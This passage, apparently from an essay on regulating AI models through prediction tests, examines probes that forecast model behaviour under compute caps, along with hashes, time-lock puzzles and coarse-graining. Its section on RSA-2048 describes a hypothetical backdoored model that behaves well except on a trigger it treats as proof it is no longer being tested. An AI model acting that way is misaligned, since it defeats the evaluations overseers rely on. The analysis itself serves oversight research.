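3. On a new prompt, they accept the prediction if the probe's confidence reaches this level. Otherwise, they let the model write its answer.
4. If no level meets the 90% target, the probe abstains on every prompt.

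On the multiple-choice questions, the probes gave a prediction 37% of the time on average. Across all 27 datasets, the method saved an average of 65% of the forward passes. It lowered the accuracy of the final answers by at most 1.34 percentage points, and accuracy rose slightly on average.

Both figures make the method look better as a forecast than it is. A model can process a whole prompt in one forward pass, so counting passes leaves out most of the compute for the prompt. With a 500-token prompt and 50-token answers, skipping 65% of the passes saves only about 6% of the FLOP. With 20,000-token answers, it saves about 63%. The accuracy figure compares answers with the truth, not with what the model would have said. The model was more likely to be wrong when a probe mispredicted it, so some wrong forecasts counted as correct answers. For a prediction test, the relevant figure is how often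 the probe agreed with the model, which was about 90% of the time when it made a prediction.

Ashok and May also trained probes to predict other behaviours.

| Behaviour | Share of prompts on which the probe committed itself | Accuracy when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | over 90% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | over 15% in one dataset, 44% in another | over 90% |
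| Breaking a required JSON data format | over 8% in two datasets, none in a third | at least 84% |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | about 4% | high |

Probes performed close to chance at predicting whether the model would get a multiple-choice question wrong. Ashok and May attribute this to the model lacking the knowledge needed to spot the error.

### What a threshold can guarantee

Ashok and May use the lowest threshold that reached 90% accuracy on the prompts they checked, and they present 90% as a guarantee for new prompts of the same kind. A threshold can reach 90% on the checked prompts by luck, especially when the probe rarely makes a prediction, so accuracy on new prompts can fall short, as the 84% on the JSON task shows.

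Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used a stricter rule in a system that stops AI agents early when a probe predicts failure. They required a statistical lower bound on the success rate, rather than the observed rate, to meet the target, and their system stops nothing if there are too few examples. Even with no mistakes in n examples, the bound at 95% confidence is only

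0.05^(1/n)

The same formula applies to a forecaster's accuracy. Establishing 90% accuracy takes 29 confident predictions without a mistake, and establishing 99% takes 299. A probe that makes confident predictions on 8% of prompts would need about 360 prompts to produce 29 of them.

A regulator also has to decide how to count abstentions. In Ashok and May's system, the model runs whenever the probe abstains. If the answers are 20,000 tokens long and the probe makes a prediction on 37% of the prompts, forecasting takes on average 64% of the compute needed to run the model, not 2.4%. If the forecaster may not run the model, an abstention is a missing forecast, and the regulator should require a minimum number of predictions. Otherwise, a developer could predict only the easiest cases and report 90% accuracy.

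### Reasoning models

The ratio is lowest for reasoning models, which write long working before they answer. Ashok and May found that their probes did slightly worse when the model wrote more, but most of the answers in their study were short explanations. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. Their probes used the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the most common of the model's five answers to a mathematics problem would be correct.

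They measured the forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For comparison, they trained one predictor on the words in the question and another on its length alone.

| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Probe | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
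| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

As the model reasoned more, it solved more problems, but the linear probe became worse at predicting which ones. The forecast is therefore least accurate when it uses the least compute relative to running the model. The probe's simplicity may explain part of the drop in accuracy. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the high reasoning setting, but it did worse than the linear probe at the medium setting and much worse at predicting how often the model would solve each problem.

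The probe predicts the outcome modestly better than the question's wording does. The same kind of probe was better at predicting how hard students find a problem than how often the model solves it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting, while the correlation with the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40.

These forecasts predict only coarse outcomes. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the exact tokens of a model's reasoning up to eight tokens ahead. The probes generally had little success, except on tasks where the reasoning follows a regular pattern.

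### Agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a model uses to chat about code or solve a single coding question. Most of these are input tokens, because each step feeds the earlier history back into the model. A provider can store the results of processing that history, so a regulator would have to decide whether repeated tokens count towards the run's compute. Either way, processing the task description takes a very small share of the compute.

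In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) cite a predictor that reached an AUROC of 0.786 on unseen programming tasks using only the tasks' text. But they warn that such scores mostly measure how well a predictor separates hard tasks from easy ones.

In their example, an agent solves one task in nine out of ten attempts and another in only one out of ten. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's success rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but only 0.50 within either task, because every attempt at the same task gets the same score. Any forecast made from the prompt alone is likewise unable to distinguish between attempts at the same task.

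A model may succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on another. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined two models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. One had both successes and failures on 41% of the tasks, and the other on 35%. For these tasks, the forecaster can at best give a probability, and the regulator needs several runs to grade it. On the remaining tasks, all ten attempts ended the same way, so a yes-or-no forecast is reasonable.

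More compute may not help much. In one collection of about 80,000 runs, a predictor that also used the first five turns reached only 0.54 within tasks. After 20 turns it reached 0.65, among the runs that lasted that long. In another collection of 67,000 runs, the predictor was still no better than chance after 20 turns. *Last Step Matters* (2026) offers one explanation. Agents on long search tasks often abandon their current direction, so early signs of uncertainty do little to predict the final result.

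Ruan and colleagues report better results with probes on the activations after each of the first six rounds. In a crafting game, their system saved 60% of tokens with a target of letting 90% of successful runs finish. However, they scored attempts at different tasks together, so the system may have succeeded partly by recognising hard tasks.

### New kinds of questions

Like the small imitation model, a probe needs far more compute for preparation than for each forecast. For one mathematics dataset, Lugoloobi and colleagues collected five answers from GPT-OSS-20B to each of 7,500 training and tuning problems. This took 37,500 answers at each reasoning setting, compared with 25,000 for the 5,000 test problems. If the regulator counted this preparation, the forecast would take more compute than the test. The preparation matters less if the developer reuses the probe. With 1,000 training answers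 of 20,000 tokens each and 100,000 later forecasts, preparation and forecasting together take only 3.4% of the compute needed to run the model.

Training the probe also teaches the developer little about why it works, which is Hubinger's objection to prediction tests in general. One reply is that a predictor that has learned only the patterns of one dataset should fail on another, so success on new kinds of questions is evidence that it has learned more than those patterns.

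Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested this with six models. For each model, they separately averaged the activations for trivia questions it answered correctly and for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. They then applied the probe to other kinds of questions without retraining it. They compared it with a predictor trained on the same trivia results, which received only a separate model's numerical summary of the question. These are the AUROC figures for Llama-3.1-8B.

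| Questions | Probe | Question text only |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Olympic medals | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

On trivia, the text-only predictor did better than the probe, so a good score on familiar questions would have shown nothing about the model's internals. The probe did better on four new kinds of questions, which suggests it captured something about the model that the text doesn't contain. But the probes failed on the word problems, where the best AUROC across the six models was 0.60, and more trivia training didn't help.

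A developer who had seen the result for simple arithmetic would have had good reason to expect the probe to work on word problems too. Lugoloobi and colleagues show that probes trained on mathematics can predict success on mathematics, so the problem is in applying a probe to a different kind of question from those it was trained on. A regulator could therefore also ask the developer to forecast how accurate the probe will be on each new kind of question, since a developer who knew what the probe measures should be able to say where it will fail.

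Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than prediction alone. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to predict how many tokens a model would spend reasoning about a mathematics problem. The predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the true number for models of several sizes. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between hard and easy problems and added it to, or subtracted it from, the model's activations. Subtracting it shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy, but the final answer stayed about the same length. The change worked at least partly by altering how likely the model was to produce the marker that ends its reasoning. This kind of knowledge would help developers in Turner's harder test, in which they predict the effect of altered activations.

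### A share of the answer or a number of passes

A cap set as a share of the full answer's compute is hard to apply because nobody knows how long the answer will be until the model has written it. Sheng and colleagues' forecasts would help with mathematics problems, but their correlation of 0.84 for one model leaves about 30% of the variation in length unexplained. Length also depends partly on chance. On school mathematics problems, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be longer, even when the researchers force the model to start that way. Agents' token use is even harder to predict. Bai and colleagues found that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. When they asked agents to predict their own token use, the estimates were too low, and their correlation with actual use was at most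 0.39.

The regulator could avoid this problem by basing the cap on the average answer length in earlier tests. But the developer could then raise the cap by training the model to write longer answers, since doubling their length nearly doubles the compute the forecaster may use.

A cap set as a share of the model's compute also lets the forecaster start running the model. Under a 10% cap, the forecaster in the first table gets 1,550 tokens of the 20,000-token answer. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Yik Siu Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) found that a linear probe on the early part of a model's reasoning could predict whether the final response would be safe. The probe did better than humans and other models that read the text of the reasoning. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) estimated an answer's length more accurately during writing than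 from the prompt. The estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait". A system that needs these tokens may be useful for monitoring, but it gets part of the outcome from the model's own output.

The alternative is to allow a fixed number of forward passes, such as one over each prompt. The forecaster can then use the same method whether the answer has 50 tokens or 20,000, and nobody has to know the length in advance. This limit also stops the forecaster from generating the start of a long answer. However, it fails for very short answers. If the model replies with a single letter, one pass over the prompt produces that letter, so the forecaster has run the test instead of predicting its result. The compute per pass also varies with the length of the prompt, and a 100,000-token document takes at least 200 times as much as a 500-token prompt. A forecaster who analyses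 the weights without running the model would need an equivalent budget in FLOP.

A regulator could combine the two rules by allowing one pass over the prompt only if the pass takes at most 10% of the full run's expected compute. For a 500-token prompt, this permits probes when the expected answer has at least 4,500 tokens. For shorter answers, the forecaster would have to use only the text of the question or a much smaller model. The cut-off is arbitrary, and a developer whose model gives 4,000-token answers might reasonably object to it. But the rule would allow probes on most long reasoning and agent runs without letting the forecaster see the first tenth of each run.

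## Behaviours with no known shortcut

A forecast may fail under a compute cap because the developer knew too little about the model, or because nobody could have found the answer without running the model. The cap treats both failures alike. To judge whether that is unfair, a regulator has to distinguish between how long it takes to describe a behaviour and how much compute it takes to predict it, which are easily confused.

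### Short descriptions and quick forecasts

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a fixed number of bits that look random. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits and takes roughly 3,000 elementary operations for a short input. Suppose a program hashes its input, then hashes the result, and so on, a million times in total. A few lines of code describe the program completely, but nobody knows how to get the final 256 bits much faster than by computing all million hashes. A forecaster limited to 1% of the program's compute can get through only 10,000 of them. It can then guess each final bit no better than someone who has never seen the program, with a 50% chance of being right.

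A telephone directory is the opposite case. If a million people have random ten-digit numbers, no description of those numbers is much shorter than the ten million digits themselves. But a forecaster with a sorted copy can find any entry in about 20 comparisons, and so can forecast every number correctly even though there is no pattern to understand.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length is a poor guide to how long the program takes to run, as the table shows.

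| | Quick to predict | Slow to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | A model that refuses every request | A million hashes in a row |
| Long description | A directory of random numbers | A million hashes, with a directory entry mixed in at each step |

A cap fails the forecaster on everything in the right-hand column, however well it understands the program.

Neural networks complicate this because they usually compute things very inefficiently, so a forecaster can have a shortcut for predicting the network even when the calculation itself has no known shortcut. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for every token, however easy the token is. All million hashes together take about 3 × 10⁹ operations, less than 2% of that. If the model worked through even one hash in its written reasoning, a forecaster who recognised the calculation could do it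 directly with a tiny fraction of the model's compute.

The cap is therefore unfair only where the system under test is already about as efficient as any known method. This is most likely when an agent runs a long program and acts on the result, because the program may use far more compute than the model does. It can also happen with trivial systems, such as a program that looks up one number in the directory. The program and its forecaster each need 20 comparisons, so the ratio is 100%.

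### What theory rules out

Some behaviours provably have no shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, which implies that programs given enough extra time can solve problems that no program can solve in less. For example, a program can solve some yes-or-no problems in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but no program can solve them in n² steps.

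The proof uses a contrarian program, which receives the text of another program, simulates that program running on that same text for about n² steps, and gives the opposite answer. Even with the overhead of simulation, the contrarian finishes within n³ steps. Suppose a forecaster is a program that always finishes within n² steps and is meant to predict the contrarian's answer on every input. When both receive the forecaster's text as input, the contrarian simulates the forecaster and gives the opposite answer, so the forecast is wrong.

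The theorem is of limited help to a regulator. The contrarian has to fool each forecaster only on some inputs, so a forecaster could be right about all the rest. The theorem also describes how running time grows with the length of the input, so it gives no figure for a particular network of fixed size. As for the million hashes, cryptographers have looked for a shortcut and not found one, but nobody has proved that none exists.

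Charles Bennett proposed a measure that combines description length and running time in *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988). An object's logical depth is, roughly, the time that the shortest programs that produce it take to run. A million zeros are shallow, because a short program prints them quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and prints it. The list made by hashing each of the first million whole numbers a million times is deep, as far as anyone knows. A few lines of code generate its 256 million bits, but only by computing 10¹² hashes.

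Bennett thought of depth as work that somebody has already done and that the owner of the object need not repeat. A forecaster with a preparation budget can likewise do the work beforehand, as long as the possible questions are few enough to work through. The forecaster could work through a million whole numbers, but not the roughly 10⁷⁷ strings of 256 bits.

### Secrets in the weights

Another famous slow computation has a shortcut for one person. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a chosen time. Their puzzle starts with a number a and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The number n is the product of two large primes, p and q. Someone who knows only n has to do all t squarings, as far as anyone knows. Someone who knows p and q can first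 calculate

e = 2ᵗ mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

and then take the remainder of aᵉ, which gives the same answer. ("Mod" means the remainder after division.) With a million squarings and an n of 2,048 bits, the shortcut takes about 3,000 multiplications, or 0.3% of the full calculation. Under a 1% cap, a forecaster who knows the primes passes and everyone else fails.

Most cryptography is hard in this way only for people who lack a secret, so using it is not enough to make a network unpredictable to a forecaster who has the weights. If a model uses a secret key to choose between answers, its choices look random to outsiders, but the key must be somewhere in the weights. Finding it could still be difficult, especially if someone has deliberately scrambled the network. A behaviour stays slow to predict for someone who can read the whole network only if the network doesn't contain such a secret. The chain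 of hashes meets this condition because it uses no secret, and the time-lock puzzle meets it if whoever made n discarded its prime factors.

### Coarser descriptions

Stephen Wolfram, who studied simple programs called cellular automata, argued that many natural systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to follow them step by step. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a rule sets every cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules.

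A complicated pattern is poor evidence of irreducibility. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and the patterns can look intricate. But after 1,024 steps, a cell is black if exactly one of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right was black at the start, so comparing those two cells replaces about a million updates.

Other rules have no known exact shortcut, and for these a forecaster can ask for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, did this systematically. Their method works roughly as follows:

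1. Group the cells into blocks of N.
2. Replace each block with a single coarse cell, according to a fixed table that discards some of the detail.
3. Look for a rule for the coarse cells such that one coarse step always gives the same result as N ordinary steps followed by the replacement.

If such a coarse rule exists, it follows the original system exactly at that level of detail. The coarse row has 1/N as many cells and needs 1/N as many steps, so the forecast takes 1/N² as many updates. For blocks of four, the compute ratio is about 6%. The ratio falls much further if the coarse rule is simple enough to have a formula.

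Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, including the two with complex behaviour. One was rule 110, which can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. According to *Prediction* (2010), a survey of forecasting in complex systems, it became relatively simple and predictable at the coarse level. But a coarse rule can itself be irreducible, and the forecaster then reduces the computation only by a fixed factor. A coarse description can also discard everything of interest, as when the table turns every block white and the forecast is always correct but useless.

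The same survey gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. The path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, yet engineers easily predict the pressure. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) extends this point to every empirical natural and social science, on the grounds that scientists need only approximate answers.

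Hash functions show that a coarser question is not always easier to answer. They are designed so that changing one input bit changes about half the output bits, and no part of the output is easier to compute than the rest. Predicting only the first bit therefore saves no compute. A forecaster can still predict, without running the function, that the first bit will be 1 for about half of a large set of inputs. Language models seem to allow some shortcuts both for averages over many inputs and for coarse properties of a single output. Small models can forecast a large model's average score, and probes can predict whether an answer will be right more easily than they can predict its exact tokens. But there is no general result on which coarse questions about a trained network have a shortcut.

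### A trigger that nobody can supply

Hubinger used the example of RSA-2048 to argue against prediction tests, and the difficulty it raises is unrelated to the forecaster's compute. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well on every input except one that contains these primes, which it can check for with a single multiplication. A tester could not have supplied the primes, so the model could treat them as proof that it is no longer in a test.

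A forecaster who finds this check in the weights can describe the behaviour in a sentence and predict it with hardly any compute. But a tester can't write the prompt that would confirm the forecast, so a forecaster who expects good behaviour everywhere does equally well on every prompt the tester can write. Raising the compute cap or asking a coarser question doesn't change this. The regulator could tell the two forecasters apart only by examining their reasons, as Chan suggests.

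In late 2026, people began to seriously discuss whether anyone can produce the primes of RSA-2048. That September, Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored RSA-896, a smaller number from the same series. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of work by one graphics processor), with no major speed-up in the algorithm. The standard formula for the algorithm's running time, without its lower-order terms, implies that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much compute, or roughly a trillion GPU-years. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also judged RSA-2048 to be out of reach of conventional computers.

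In late November, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a way to break it. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that the National Security Agency, in its guidance, suggested RSA with longer, 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the systems or publish their methods.

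As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly factored RSA-2048, and the announcements don't show that anyone can. But they make it unsafe to assume that the published methods are the best anyone has. Hubinger's argument holds even if someone has a better one, because the trigger could be another problem whose solution is hard to find but easy to check, such as finding an input with a given hash.

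Even a theoretical breakthrough might not make it practical to find the primes. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* describes a hypothetical factoring method that takes n¹⁰ steps for a number of n bits. Theorists would call this efficient because the time grows only as a power of the length. For RSA-2048, it would need 1.3 × 10³³ operations, which would take about 41 million years at 10¹⁸ operations per second. A compute ratio depends on the actual number of operations, so a regulator can't determine it from a problem's theoretical class.

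### When an explanation should exist

A conjecture from ARC helps to separate behaviour that has a reason behind it from behaviour that is a coincidence. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that apparent outrageous coincidences in mathematics have a reason behind them. Eric Neyman of ARC turned this into a precise claim about computation in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

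The claim concerns reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. It is about the circuits in which no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output does so one time in 1,024. A random circuit should therefore turn about a thousand of those inputs into outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the chance that it does this for none of them is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. If a circuit does it for none, something in the circuit's structure is presumably the reason.

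Neyman conjectures that there is a fast program that checks a circuit using some advice about it. For every circuit with this property, some reasonably short advice would make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice would. The advice would only have to point out structure that random circuits almost never have, not prove that the circuit has the property. Nobody has proved the conjecture.

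It does not cover the last 256 bits of a chain of hashes, because they are not surprising. ARC treats chance in networks the same way. In its example, a network outputs 1 on 49% of 1,024 combinations by luck. The advice leaves out the 49%, which is part of the network's "unexplainable randomness".

This suggests that a regulator assessing a prediction test should look at what the forecaster missed. If a model refuses all 1,000 requests on one subject and about half of the requests on every other subject, there is almost certainly a reason, and a developer who didn't foresee it lacks some knowledge of the model. If the refusals look like coin flips under every analysis anyone has tried, a developer who answered "50%" may have known everything that could be known. Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that an explanation exists and that a program can check it. A developer with a limited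 budget might need far longer to find that explanation.

### Coarser questions and honest doubt

When a behaviour has no known shortcut, the simplest remedy is to ask the forecaster about something that has one. Suppose a purchasing agent chooses among ten approved suppliers by running a long chain of hashes on the order number. A forecaster under a tight compute cap will name the right supplier about 10% of the time. But it can predict with near certainty that the agent will choose an approved supplier, which is probably what a regulator wants to know.

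The regulator has to set the level of detail, based on the harm it wants to prevent, because a developer free to choose would pick questions that anyone could answer. Coarser questions aren't always easier to answer. If the chain of hashes decides whether the agent deletes a customer's files, "will it delete them?" is about as coarse as a useful question can be, but for a particular order it is no easier to answer than a more detailed one.

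Where no better question exists, a forecaster should be able to say that it doesn't know, which Chan's yes-or-no format doesn't allow. Suppose a good forecaster can get 95% of the answers right on 800 of 1,000 questions, and the other 200 depend on something like a hash. Every forecaster with that level of skill gets about 86% right overall, whether or not it knows which 200 it can't predict. Scoring probabilities instead distinguishes the forecasters that know from those that don't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

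| Forecaster | Confidence on the 800 | Confidence on the 200 | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which questions are hopeless | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.088 |
| Knows only its overall accuracy | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.120 |
| Is equally sure of everything | 95% | 95% | 86% | 0.129 |

The first forecaster has learned which of the model's behaviours it cannot predict. But questions whose answers nobody can predict contribute 0.050 to its score, more than half of the total. If the test had 500 of these questions instead of 200, the same forecaster would score 0.149, worse than the overconfident one in the table. A fixed pass mark would therefore still penalise developers for the mix of questions.

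### The best known predictor and a list of exceptions

A regulator could correct for the mix by comparing the developer with the best predictor that anyone has found under the same cap:

skill = (developer's accuracy − control group's accuracy) / (best known accuracy − control group's accuracy)

If the control group gets 50%, the best known predictor 60% and the developer 58%, the developer has closed 80% of the gap. This is a fairer mark for a hard behaviour than the raw 58%, which looks like a failure. On the chain of hashes, the best predictor and the control group both get 50%, so there is no skill to measure and the formula gives no result. When the gap is very small, the score depends mostly on luck. If the best known predictor gets 51%, a single percentage point separates no skill from full marks.

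The greater difficulty is finding the best known predictor. The developer of a new model may be the only one with its weights, in which case the regulator would be marking the developer's forecast against itself. A developer that knew a better method would have no reason to reveal it. The regulator would therefore need an independent team with the same access and budget. Even then, the developer would get full marks if both teams knew equally little about how to predict the model.

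The last remedy is a separate list of behaviours that developers don't have to predict exactly. This follows Chan's warning against limits so strict that even well-understood models fail. For each behaviour on the list, the developer would have to either show that it depends on a computation that experts already consider slow, such as a chain of hashes, or provide a record of serious attempts to predict it, including who made them and how much compute they used.

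Cryptographers build confidence in a similar way. They trust a system after it has survived repeated attempts to break it, as Anthropic and OpenAI describe in their statement. The events that led to the statement also show the weakness of a list of behaviours with no known shortcut. Flaws can go unnoticed in mathematics that people have relied on for years, and those who find one may have good reasons to keep it quiet. Entries would need an expiry date and a fresh attempt to find a shortcut at each renewal. Most behaviours of a language model also have a much shorter history of failed attempts than RSA does, so "nobody can predict this" would often mean that hardly anyone has tried.

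A list also creates a bad incentive. If an entry excused the developer from predicting any of a behaviour's consequences, the easiest way to avoid a difficult question would be to make the model's behaviour depend on a hash. The exemption should therefore cover only the exact outcome. The purchasing agent's developer would still have to predict which suppliers the agent might pick and how often it would pick each one.

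### Unfair to whom?

A developer given a low score under a tight compute cap can reasonably complain that the score penalises it for something nobody could know, much like the structureless errors that weakened the guarantees in Gross and colleagues' proofs. The complaint is correct if the score is meant to measure understanding.

But a regulator deciding whether to release a model is concerned with the risk to its users, which is the same whether the developer was careless or the behaviour has no shortcut. Chan's case for caution after poor predictions doesn't depend on who is at fault. He also notes that underestimating a model's capabilities may harm society more than overestimating them. By the same reasoning, when a developer answers "cannot say" about a dangerous behaviour, the regulator should plan for it to occur.

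Unpredictability, however, is a strong reason for caution only if the unpredictable part of the behaviour can determine whether the outcome is harmless or harmful. A model that generates passwords should be unpredictable, and it would be defective if a forecaster could work out its passwords with 1% of the compute needed to run it. Similarly, nobody needs to know which approved supplier an agent will choose.

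A regulator can respect both arguments by grading the developer against the best known predictor and separately recording which harmful outcomes nobody could predict within the cap. A developer could then get a good mark and still be refused permission to release the model. For the agent that deletes files, the developer may have understood the chain of hashes perfectly and reported honestly that it couldn't foresee the result for any given order. The regulator should leave the mark unchanged and require the developer to base the deletion decision on something other than the hash.
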